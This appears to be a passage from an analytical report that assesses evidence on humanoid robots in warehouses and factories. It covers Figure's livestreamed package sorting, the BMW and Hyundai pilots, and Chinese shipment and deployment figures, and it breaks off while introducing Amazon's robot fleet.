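The most exact published definition of failure came from Polymarket, which ran a bet on how long the robots would last. According to Struct, which tracks such bets, a failure began when the package counter stopped rising for two minutes. A robot could have passed that test by sorting 30 packages an hour, a fortieth of its actual pace. By 18 May, bettors gave a 99% chance that the failure-free run would last between 100 and 200 hours, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. They may have seen a two-minute stop, or they may have thought that the contest had ended the original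 run. Figure could show whether there was such a stop by publishing the counter's log.

Viewers gave different accounts of how bad the mistakes were. A TechRadar reporter watched part of the first shift and saw only a couple of errors (*Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*). Timm thought the robots were nearly perfect with soft packages but noticed many boxes with the label facing sideways. Pain estimated that a robot flung one package in a hundred off the side of the belt (*I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages*, 2026). Pain also saw robots reach about an inch short, try five or six times, then raise their arms, shift their feet and start again.

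These are impressions, and Figure does not appear to have published an error rate for the run. Adcock came closest in a Bloomberg interview carried by The Star, where he gave a goal of a 90% success rate in turning packages for the barcode scanner. At exactly 90%, the robots would have put about 25,000 of the 249,560 packages on the belt the wrong way. The true number could be higher, since 90% was still a goal, or lower, if Adcock meant only the packages that arrive with the label up and need flipping.

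The difference between a stoppage and an error matters to a warehouse. At 90% accuracy, robots handling 1,248 packages an hour would sort 1,123 correctly, and the other 125 would need a second attempt. A person assigned to those would have to handle one every 29 seconds on average.

### Whether anyone was helping

Many viewers suspected that people were steering the robots. One robot seemed to touch its head, as an operator might when adjusting a headset. Adcock replied that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that the robots ran entirely on their onboard computers. He said a robot raises its left hand whenever it turns towards the packages, to keep the hand out of the way. Pain independently noticed the same movement and saw that it kept the arm clear of a metal wall.

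A movement that recurs at every turn looks more like a learned habit than an operator's fidgeting. TechRadar also dismissed the suspicion, partly because it thought Figure had no reason to lie. That is a poor argument, since the company is valued at about $39 billion on the promise of autonomous robots. Nobody outside Figure has checked Adcock's claim that the robots weren't teleoperated, but their steady pace and repeated, rather stupid mistakes make it likely that he was telling the truth.

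Simpler human help is harder to rule out. Pain thought that someone off camera was nudging packages down the chute with what looked like a broom handle when the robot got stuck. If so, that was intervention in the ordinary sense, even though nobody touched the robot. Someone presumably picked up the fallen packages too. If one in a hundred fell, about 2,500 would have left the belt during the run, and the supply would have dwindled unless a person kept putting them back. Such help would hardly affect the economics if it took a minute every hour, but it would cancel much of the saving if someone had to stand by all day.

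### What a real sorting line would add

Figure's robots put every package on the same belt, a job that logistics firms usually call induction rather than sorting. Sorting means sending each parcel towards the right destination. FedEx describes a purpose-built arm that reads each label and places the package in one of up to 100 destinations. It handles up to 1,000 packages an hour, somewhat fewer than Figure's robots.

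The belt also looped back to the start. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, drawing on Business Insider, quotes the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship, who said the large loop carried the same packages round repeatedly and the run tested reliability rather than realistic throughput. The total of 249,560 therefore includes repeat handling of the same packages. If the loop held 500 packages, the robots would have handled each one about 500 times.

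A loop makes the job easier in several ways. The robot never handles a new kind of package. If a package goes past with its label up, it comes round again, and nobody's delivery is late. The supply is also steady, whereas a real depot may get three truckloads at once and then nothing for an hour.

Real parcels also vary much more in size than the small boxes and bags Figure used, which its robots could turn in their fingers. A heavy carton would need both arms and a different stance. If a label were torn or missing, the robot would have to recognise that there was no readable barcode to find and set the package aside for a person. It would also have to clear jams, and two parcels wedged in a chute need a firm pull in the right place. If Pain was right about the broom handle, Figure's robots were not clearing even minor blockages reliably.

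Humanoid Guide reports similar criticism from Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University. Howard found the length of the run impressive but said the machines still looked like a "science project". She pointed to barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the conveyor, and noted that the robots were doing only one small part of package sorting. The errors are a more serious problem than the narrow scope. Many people do only that part for a whole shift, so a robot that did it reliably would be useful even if it could do nothing else.

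Asked about the livestream, Agility's Jonathan Hurst answered, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He was referring to Digit's work for customers including GXO, Schaeffler and Amazon. He was right that Digit already had a paying customer, which Figure's livestream lacked. But Figure's robots set a faster pace, passing 100,000 packages in 81 hours, while Digit took about 17 months to move 100,000 totes. A tote is bigger than a package and Digit has to walk with it, but Agility has published nothing to show that its robots had kept up a similar pace for eight days without a break.

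### How much endurance 200 hours can show

Figure said it would continue until a robot failed, according to The Rundown Robotics, but it stopped at 200 hours without reporting a failure. If breakdowns happen at random, 200 hours without one gives 95% confidence only that the team of robots averages less than one breakdown every 67 hours. A warehouse that ran the team for 20 hours a day could therefore have about two breakdowns a week. The robots may be far more reliable than that, but it would take a longer run to show it.

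A part that is gradually wearing out may show no sign of trouble in its first week. If three robots shared the work equally, each handled about 83,000 packages. At one grasp per package, that is between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the rated life Pei gives for leading robot hands. Figure would have had to keep the robots running for at least three more weeks to reach the point where hands with those ratings should start to fail.

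### Compared with the one-hour run of 2025

Figure had shown the same job a year earlier with its previous robot, Figure 02. Xataka On's *After Working Alone for an Hour, the Figure 02 Robot Can Retain* describes the robot sorting packages for an hour without interruption. At the 4.05 seconds per package that Figure reported at the time, it would have handled about 890. The 2026 run lasted 200 times as long, at a 40% higher pace.

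Rivière and Denain put the 2025 robot at only about a quarter of a worker's speed, but by Adcock's three-second standard it was at nearly three-quarters. Claims about "human speed" therefore mean little unless the people and task are specified.

Figure was more open about accuracy in 2025. *Scaling Helix* reported that the share of labels facing the right way for scanning had risen from about 70% to about 95%. Its detailed results show a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A version that took 4.31 seconds per package got 94.4% right, while a larger network that took 4.05 seconds stayed "above 92%". If the 2026 robots were still below 90% at 2.89 seconds, Figure may have gained some of the extra speed by giving up accuracy.

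It would have been worthwhile if judged by the number of packages placed correctly per hour. At 92% accuracy, the 2025 robot placed about 820 correctly in an hour, and the 2026 team would have needed only 66% accuracy to match it. But a sorting line also has to deal with every package that the scanner can't read, and at 90% accuracy the 2026 team would have produced nearly twice as many of those each hour as the 2025 robot did. Timm believed that the belt in the livestream ended at a scanner. If he was right, Figure could calculate the success rate for the whole run from the scanner's records.

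## Parts handling in car plants at BMW and Hyundai

Figure's sorting run took place in its own building, with no customer checking the results. Its previous robot, Figure 02, had spent much of 2025 in a BMW factory, where BMW kept its own records. Car plants are also relevant to warehouse work because much of the labour in them is logistics. Trucks deliver thousands of different parts, and people store them, pick them and bring them to the assembly line in the right order. Schaeffler and Toyota have chosen Digit for similar carrying jobs.

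### Three metal parts and a welding fixture

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, builds SUVs, including the X3. In the body shop, Figure 02 picked up three pieces of sheet metal and set them in a welding fixture, a frame that holds parts in position while conventional robot arms weld them. A person normally does this job, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says the main difficulty is placing parts within 5 millimetres of their target in two seconds.

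The parts are rigid and always the same three, so they are much easier to recognise and grip than a bag of socks. But 5 millimetres is a tight tolerance for a humanoid. Holson estimated the precision of robots trained by teleoperation at one to three centimetres.

### Adcock's fleet and BMW's single robot

BMW and Figure announced a commercial agreement in January 2024, according to The Next Web (2026). A first trial lasted several weeks. When BMW Group announced the results that August, it said it had no Figure robots at the plant and no definite timetable for bringing any there.

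In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". A BMW spokesman, Steve Wilson, told Fortune that only one Figure robot worked at the plant at a time, and that it was handling parts outside production hours. The robot moved into live production sometime in March, still the only one operating and doing one job. At the end of the month Adcock posted a video of it, writing "This isn't a test". A second robot stood idle in the video, and BMW would not say what it was for. Adcock did not reply to Fortune's questions.

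BMW's account is more credible, since BMW was also promoting the project and had no obvious reason to understate it. BMWBLOG later reported that two robots shared the job, one working while the other charged, which would be an innocent explanation for the second robot. But two robots are hardly a fleet, and "end-to-end" was wrong on any reading, because the robot did a single step in one part of the plant. Adcock described the work as finished when Figure had barely begun it, and Figure later achieved only part of it.

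### What the robots did in 1,250 hours

Figure retired the robots in November 2025 and published totals for their work. It said they had run for over 1,250 hours in 11 months at the plant and loaded over 90,000 parts, which went into more than 30,000 X3s. BMW Group later gave essentially the same totals, though it put the period at ten months. These totals have better support than most numbers about humanoids because BMW can check the number of cars against its own production records, though it may have taken the running hours from Figure.

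The robots added 90,000 metal parts to 30,000 cars, or three per car, so the count of cars makes their contribution sound larger than it was.

Figure also set targets for speed, accuracy and interventions. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) points out that the company did not share data on how well the robots met them.

| Measure | Target | Published result |
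|---|---|---|
| Complete cycle | 84 seconds | Not published |
| Loading, after the fixture door opens | 37 seconds | Not published |
| Cycles with all three parts loaded correctly | Over 99% per shift | Not published |
| Interventions | Zero per shift | Not published |

To meet the accuracy target, the robot has to place each part correctly about 99.7% of the time, if a cycle counts as a success only when all three parts are right. A ten-hour shift at the target pace contains about 430 cycles, so a robot that met the target could still get four of them wrong, and it would have to correct those itself to avoid an intervention.

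Figure's totals allow a rough check on speed. Loading 90,000 parts at three per cycle takes 30,000 cycles, and

30,000 × 84 seconds = 2,520,000 seconds = 700 hours.

Over 1,250 hours of running time, the robots loaded an average of 72 parts an hour and took an average of 150 seconds per cycle. At the target pace, the same work would have taken only 56% of that time.

The robots may have spent some of the other 550 hours waiting for reasons unrelated to their ability. A body shop stops when a welding arm develops a fault or the next station backs up, and a robot waiting for the fixture door to open may still count as running. Practice could account for more of those hours. An 11-month period ending in November 2025 would have started around December 2024, so it probably includes the months when the robot worked only outside production hours. If Figure counted those hours but not the parts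 handled in them, the average understates its robots' speed in production.

The robots may also have taken much longer than 84 seconds for most of the year, or stopped often and waited for someone to restart them. Figure writes that "every intervention logged" helped it design the next robot, which implies that people did intervene and that Figure could publish the number of interventions.

The running time is also too short for ten months of the ten-hour weekday shifts that both companies describe. Those shifts would total about 2,150 hours, whereas 1,250 hours is 25 weeks' worth. So the robots either worked full shifts for about six months or ran for little more than half of each shift. Figure's reference to "six months of daily runtime" supports the first explanation, and six months of regular shifts is still a long test for a humanoid.

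BMW concluded that the project had shown "measurable added value", but it did not publish the measurement. Many robots that work in a laboratory fail outside it, but BMW said the move from laboratory to factory went faster than it had expected. It chose the body shop because that area was already highly automated and the staff were used to new machines, and it installed safety barriers and wireless connections for the robots. A warehouse with little automation would need more preparation before a robot could start.

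BMW calls the project a pilot, and neither company has disclosed what BMW paid, if anything. The project therefore belongs at the third of the five levels of evidence, a pilot at a customer's site, though it was unusually long and ran on a real production line.

### The forearm

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. The forearm failed most often. It fits three joints' worth of movement into a narrow space where heat builds up, and it contained a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. In Figure 03, the company removed this board and the cables that flexed with the wrist, so each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the main computer. This should help, because a cable that bends thousands of times a day eventually breaks.

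The pilot was too short to show how long the hands last. If the two robots shared the work equally, each loaded about 45,000 parts. Even if both hands gripped every part, each hand would have used only 9% to 15% of the rated life Pei gives for leading hands.

The work was a better test of the legs. Figure estimates that the robots took 1.2 million steps and walked more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). This works out at 11 metres per cycle, in 40 short steps of 27 centimetres. Figure has not said whether a robot ever fell.

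### Sorting parts into the right order

BMW announced in June 2026 that Figure 03 would sequence parts at Spartanburg, arranging them in the order the assembly line needs them. One car may need a black trim piece and the next a grey one, and the worker who fits them has no time to search through a box. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot picks them out and places them in a trolley. The trolley then goes to a collection point, where an automated train or mobile robot picks up the parts and takes them to the line.

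This logistics work is much more like filling an order from warehouse shelves than loading a welding fixture is. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains that parts may have shifted or turned in their container, or be partly hidden behind others. The robot has to step and lean while holding thin-walled parts in both hands, fit each part into the correct slot, and pull the heavy trolley along. The range of parts is still far narrower than in an online retailer's warehouse, and BMW knows every part's shape in advance.

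Carmakers have a good reason to start with parts handling rather than the assembly line. BMWBLOG reports that BMW's lines finish a car every 55 to 56 seconds, with workers climbing in and out while it moves. BMW told journalists it could not see a robot doing that in the near future. A robot that fills a trolley can stand on a still floor. If each car needs one part from the trolley, the robot has almost a minute per part. Figure 02 averaged 72 parts an hour, including all delays, which would be just enough to keep up.

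Accuracy is likely to be the harder requirement. If the robot filled each slot in a 20-slot trolley correctly 99% of the time, about 18% of trolleys would reach the line with at least one wrong or missing part. At 99.9% accuracy per slot, about 2% would.

Neither company has published how many parts Figure 03 sorts in an hour, how many it puts in the wrong slot or how often it needs help. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling on the move at BMW Spartanburg* gives an eyewitness account of the robot filling a trolley, which confirms that it can do the job but not that it can do it all day. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) presents the robot as already at work, but Figure called its appearance there a first demonstration, and BMW said that development was continuing both at the plant and at Figure. BMW's willingness to try a second Figure robot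 is mildly encouraging evidence about the first, but the companies have not announced an order, a price or a number of robots.

### A humanoid on wheels in Leipzig

Figure argues that a fixed arm could not do the sequencing job, because the work involves moving around and pulling a trolley. A wheeled robot with two arms might manage it, and BMW is testing one, AEON, on other tasks in Leipzig, Germany. AEON comes from the Swiss-based robotics unit of Hexagon, a maker of measuring equipment. Arnaud Robert, who runs the unit, told journalists that wheels had proved by far the most efficient way to move across a factory's very even floors. AEON can also change its own battery in 23 seconds.

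BMW first tried AEON at the plant in December 2025. It began the actual pilot in June 2026, in battery assembly and component production, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). BMW expected to have two of the robots in production by the end of the year.

Robert said that AEON can work on its own after about 20 demonstrations by teleoperation, but at Leipzig BMW's engineers recorded about 2,000 for a single task, picking parts from a bin. They could then train a model overnight, and BMW says that conventional automation would have taken much longer. Each new job will require the same effort unless the robot can apply what it has already learned. *BMW é mais uma alemã que aposta na manufatura robotizada* (Automotive Business, 2026) reports that by September 2026 BMW was also recording the movements involved in real work to train humanoids.

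### Atlas and Hyundai's plan for 2028

Hyundai has announced far larger numbers than BMW, for a robot made by a company it owns. It held 88% of Boston Dynamics when the company unveiled the production version of Atlas in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026) reports that Hyundai had bought the rest by July. Hyundai profits if Atlas looks successful, so an order from Hyundai is much weaker evidence than one from an outside customer.

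Under the January plan, Hyundai Motor Group would be able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. Atlas would start work that year sequencing parts at the Metaplant, Hyundai's car factory near Savannah, Georgia, and move on to assembling components by 2030. Hyundai now plans to deploy about 25,000 of the robots at Hyundai and Kia plants around the world "over the next few years", according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). At full capacity, the planned robot factory could build that many in ten months.

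The factory doesn't seem to exist yet. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) said in October that Hyundai had built it, but Lee quotes a Hyundai official who said in September that the group was still planning it. For now, Boston Dynamics makes Atlas at its headquarters. The company committed all the robots due for delivery in 2026 to Google DeepMind and to the Robotics Metaplant Application Center, a Hyundai training centre at the Metaplant.

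The centre began pilot operations in June and opened fully on 22 September. It is laid out like a section of a car plant, with vehicle bodies, shelves and workbenches, but is not part of the production line. Trainers there use teleoperation to teach Atlas to prepare materials and put parts in order, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). A documentary that Boston Dynamics made with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studio shows Atlas lifting a wheel and tyre with both arms and carrying parts from a workbench, while researchers stand beside it and watch its movements on monitors. The film is promotional, so it shows what Atlas is practising but not how reliably it works.

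Boston Dynamics has also tested Atlas in the car factory itself. In October 2025 a research model, 15 centimetres shorter than the production version, sorted roof racks there for the assembly line without human control. Boston Dynamics refers to a "completed deployment" at Hyundai in 2025, apparently meaning this test. The term is generous, since CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory* describes the robot its crew saw as learning the job.

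Atlas was still learning tasks at the training centre in mid-November 2026, and Boston Dynamics was still verifying its performance, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). The plan is on schedule so far, as the centre opened in 2026 as promised and Hyundai confirmed the 2028 start in July. Hyundai's first date is more believable than many of Musk's were, because it left two years for one fairly simple job. The target of 25,000 robots is less believable, because it depends on a factory still to be built and on results that Atlas has yet to produce. Hyundai's workers have gone on strike over the robots, and Kia's union has asked for a body to protect workers' rights as automation spreads. Such opposition could delay the robots at some plants even if they work well.

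Boston Dynamics has not published a success rate, a work rate or an intervention count for Atlas in a factory. Such figures are available for Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, which has been on sale for years. Two Spots at a GlobalFoundries chip plant in Singapore have carried out more than 90,000 inspections since April 2026, with a mission success rate of 99%. GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas early in 2027, initially to find out which jobs it could do. Those tests could produce the first figures for Atlas from a customer that doesn't own Boston Dynamics.

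## China's large shipments and what the robots do

BMW and GXO have each used only a few humanoids, while Chinese companies ship thousands a month. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). In the first half of the year, most went to shows, laboratories and centres that collect training data, and about one in twenty went to warehousing and logistics.

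### The largest makers

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year. Five Chinese companies shipped 86% of them.

| Maker | Shipped, January to June 2026 | Share | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 | 43% | Shows, rentals, guiding visitors, research, some factory lines |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 31% | Research and education |
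| Galbot | over 1,100 | 5% | Pharmacies, with tests in factories |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | 4% | Car and electronics factories |
| Leju | 650 | 3% | Data-collection centres |

Much of the demand is for small robots such as AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1, which are better suited to stage performances or laboratory work than to handling heavy cartons. The carmaker XPeng is not among the five, but *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) names it with Unitree as a company speeding up mass production. American makers ship far fewer robots. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026).

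Few of the Chinese robots are likely to reach American warehouses soon, because the US government banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026.

### Why the counts disagree

Other organisations have counted shipments for the same six months and reached very different totals. *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (第一财经, 2026) gives figures from two more research firms, IDC and Smart Analytics Global (SAG). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's count, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's count.

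| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| SAG | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | over 40,000 from China |

The committee's total for six months is higher than Counterpoint's for nine. The two highest counts come from industry groups, which is a reason to prefer the lower ones, but the research firms also disagree with each other.

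Shipment totals depend partly on what counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint includes Galbot's pharmacy robot, which has a head, a torso and two arms but moves on wheels. Robotics Press' *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025* puts about 1,400 of AgiBot's 2025 robots, or 28%, in its G series of mobile manipulators rather than its two-legged ranges. A firm that counted only robots with legs would exclude all of these.

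Shipment counts also vary by method. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China cover only sales to outside customers and omit prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers keep for their own use (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). If a company sent 100 robots to its own training centre, one method could count 100 shipments and another none. A robot sold to a rental firm counts as one shipment however much it is used.

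The research firms also have to estimate shipments. Counterpoint estimates that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 robots, while AgiBot told reporters it had shipped more than 8,600. SAG estimates Unitree's shipments at about 5,900, and Counterpoint estimates them at over 7,000.

*China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) both draw on IDC's data, and their figures are probably compatible. The 77.9% seems to be the share of robots that went to buyers in China, and the 95% the share that Chinese companies made. If so, Chinese companies exported about one in six of the humanoids shipped worldwide.

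### Where the robots go

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Worldwide, roughly 2,900 robots went to factories and 1,100 to warehouses in those six months. Chinese factories alone installed 295,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, more than thirty times the rate at which humanoids now go to factories and warehouses worldwide.

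IDC's split is similar, with research and education, shows, and government data centres taking 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that SAG found almost the opposite, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70%. SAG may count robots that rental firms buy for parties as commercial. Unitree accounts for 31% of SAG's total, and SAG says that research, education and performances are still an important part of Unitree's business. If most of Unitree's robots went to those uses, SAG could reach 70% only by classing nearly all other makers' robots as industrial or commercial, including the AgiBot X2s that dance at events.

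A robot can sell well without being able to do much, because buyers can rent it out as an attraction. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) describes Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou who bought a humanoid for $30,000 and rents it out for $443 a day to draw crowds at exhibitions. At that rate, 68 days of bookings cover the purchase price. Ai calls today's robots "basically oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own.

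Zhou Yong, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, expects humanoids to start by dancing and greeting guests, then take on narrow jobs such as sorting packages, and finally work in homes, according to WIRED's *The $6 Billion Chinese Startup Trying to Build Hands for Every Robot*. Based on Counterpoint's and IDC's figures, most shipments are still for the first of these stages or for the research needed for the second.

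It is harder to tell how many humanoids do productive work, because a robot sent to a factory may be there for a trial. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* estimates that under 10% of 2025's robots were in real-world applications. Shipment estimates for that year range from about 13,000 (Omdia) to about 20,000 (BofA Global Research), so fewer than 2,000 would be at work. The article is scornful of humanoids, but its estimate is consistent with IDC's findings. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of 2025's robots were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, with only "early pilots" in manufacturing and logistics. Counterpoint's figure of about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 is best treated as an upper limit on the number added to industrial work.

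The third quarter probably didn't change this much. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the growth. Counterpoint Research's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would account for 72% of the robots installed in 2027. Their share would have to quadruple from 18% in early 2026.

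### UBTech's robots against a human worker

UBTech, which sells mainly to factories, reported that its humanoids are 30% to 50% less efficient than people, according to Prof G Media. That would mean 50% to 70% of a worker's output. Other accounts put the robots at 30% to 50% of human productivity, which would be much worse.

Reuters published a lower figure than either in August 2026. When its reporters visited a training centre in Liuzhou, southern China, in April, a staff member said the robots did simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed or output. SigmaLive ran the report as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*. UBTech supplied the centre's humanoids under an $18 million contract with the regional government. The robots practise sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee, and the reporters watched one struggle to carry crates.

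The difference between these figures matters even if robots can work long hours. A robot at 20% of human output that runs for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in four hours, so replacing one eight-hour shift would take two robots at 20% but only one at 40%.

The Liuzhou figure is one employee's estimate from a site where robots are being trained. A robot that had practised a single factory task for months could well be faster. But the employee had little reason to make the robots look bad, and expected them to catch up with people in two to three years.

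In 2025 UBTech and the carmaker Zeekr also tested UBTech's humanoids at a working factory in Ningbo on sorting materials, moving boxes and handling components. Zeekr's parent company, Geely, has since told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line". Neither company's account includes the number of robots or their work rate. Geely would probably have mentioned the humanoids if it had found them worth keeping on the line.

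UBTech has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its line of factory robots, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It shipped about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it would need to ship about 4,000 in the second half to meet the target.

### AgiBot's factories and Galbot's pharmacies

AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts. Counterpoint Research calls this tangible progress but doesn't say how many robots are involved, how fast they work or how often they make errors. AgiBot has also launched packages for seven kinds of work, including industrial carrying and parcel sorting, but no results are given for these either.

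Galbot has published more, and its robots' work is closer to warehouse picking. It is putting them into pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities. When an order arrives, the robot rolls to the right shelf, finds the product with its cameras, and takes it with a gripper or suction cup. A pharmacy typically holds 5,000 to 6,000 products in 30 to 50 square metres, which is far more variety than Digit's identical totes or the three metal parts at BMW.

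The robot takes about a minute to pick and prepare a product, and Galbot says it succeeds more than 95% of the time. At that rate, it would handle about 60 items an hour and fail on up to three. Galbot says most failures happen because the robot doesn't grip the item. In a pharmacy, this is much less serious than handing over the wrong medicine, and easier for the robot to detect.

A minute per item is fast enough for a pharmacy that receives an order every few minutes, but too slow for a busy picking station. Rivière and Denain put the success rate of purpose-built picking robots above 99%. Galbot has not timed its robots against people, but it believes they could be as productive overall by working continuously. Reuters saw one of the robots at a Beijing pharmacy, but the speed and success rate are Galbot's own figures.

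### Targets, subsidies and public buyers

China's government wants humanoids partly because its workforce is shrinking. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists humanoid robotics as a strategically important future industry, according to Macao Magazine. In July 2026 an official at the industry ministry said the country expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids that year. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 62,000 in the fourth quarter to reach that total, nearly four times as many as in the third. By the Committee of 100's count, they had reached 40% of it by June.

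The state is also a large customer. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 completed public tenders and found that governments at all levels had spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026. The total was $62 million in the same period of 2025 and $6 million in 2024. UBTech depends heavily on state buyers. In the last quarter of 2025 it won at least $123 million of contracts to supply state-owned enterprises, slightly more than its entire humanoid revenue for that year.

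Some of this demand comes from orders to local officials rather than from a need for the robots. In June 2026 the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies announced that ten provinces must each find at least 20 sites where humanoids and AI systems can train on real work. If each of those 200 sites took 100 robots, about as many as Liuzhou has, they would take 20,000 in total, more than were shipped worldwide in the third quarter.

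Private buyers and makers get help as well. Beijing's E-Town district offers robot companies sales subsidies, free workspace, computing support and vouchers for buying data. Lingyi iTech, a parts supplier, opened a factory there in May with an initial target of 10,000 robots a year. The factory went from planning to production in four months, which a company vice-president credited to municipal support.

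Reuters overstates the government's role a little when it concludes that public purchases and subsidies, rather than market forces, have created the demand so far. Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid market to be worth $2 billion in 2026. If half of that fell in the first six months, direct public purchases made up less than a quarter of the market in that period. Some buyers have commercial reasons. Ai Lin, for example, bought a robot because people would pay to see it dance. But that purchase is not evidence of demand for warehouse labour, and many of the more industrial purchases come from public bodies, which can have reasons to buy a robot that isn't yet worth its price.

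### Cheaper robots, more data and too many factories

Supporters of the build-up argue that China is repeating what it did with solar panels and electric cars, where subsidised overproduction drove down prices and left a few very competitive companies. Prices are falling. The average price of Leju's full-size Kuavo fell by 26% in 2025, to about $46,000, which is less than the $50,000 to $60,000 that Morgan Stanley estimated for the parts alone in a previous-generation Optimus built in small numbers. LinkerBot sells its simplest five-fingered hand for $600 in China and makes about 5,000 hands a month, according to Humanoid.guide's *China's humanoid robot hands race targets useful manipulation*.

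Low prices can also be a sign of too many robots. The daily rent for a dancing humanoid fell from roughly $1,500 in 2025 to between $440 and $600 in 2026. China has more than 150 humanoid companies, and its economic planning agency said in November 2025 that firms were crowding into the market before the technology and business models had matured. Solar panels and cars were already mature products when China expanded production, so makers only had to make them cheaper, whereas a humanoid that works at a fifth of a person's speed also has to get better.

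Robert Wu, a technology investor in Shanghai, argues that overproduction will bring this improvement too, because companies need data to train their models and many robots to collect it. The analyst Poe Zhao cites industry estimates that the sector has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data and needs 100 million. If 10,000 robots each recorded six hours a day on 250 days a year, they would add 15 million hours annually, and the sector would reach 100 million in under seven years.

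But they would also need 10,000 people to operate them. When Reuters visited Liuzhou, a dozen trainers were guiding some of more than 100 robots, so another hundred robots would have raised the shipment count without adding any data. Even an experienced trainer got a usable movement only about once in 50 attempts, and a novice once in 300. Robots at parties and trade fairs learn even less about handling goods. Companies can also collect data without humanoids, as Dyna Robotics did with wearable cameras.

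The argument about cost is therefore better supported than the one about data. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, regards waste as "part of the discovery mechanism" in this kind of industrial policy, but says overcapacity is hard to unwind. Many founders and investors expect weaker companies to start failing or merging in late 2026 or 2027, when they think officials will cut subsidies. The suppliers of cheap motors, gears and hands would probably survive, and robot makers outside China could buy from them where trade rules allow.

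## Amazon and robots built for one warehouse job

Humanoids compete for warehouse work with people and with purpose-built robots, of which Amazon has the largest fleet. Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025, according to Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, loosely estimates that Amazon may have had 1.5 million by November 2026, roughly one per employee.

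Most of these robots carry things. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that only a few thousand were arms that can pick up a product or parcel, as 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports.

### How the machines divide the work

Amazon started with carrying because a robot can do it without grasping anything. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose low wheeled robots slid under a shelf unit, lifted it and took it to a worker. That removed most of the walking from picking, but a person still had to find and take out each product. Amazon's later version, Hercules, is about 20 centimetres high and can lift about 567 kilograms. It navigates by reading floor markers in an area that only authorised specialists may enter, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

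Amazon opened a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024 as a template for others. Amazon describes eight robotic systems there.

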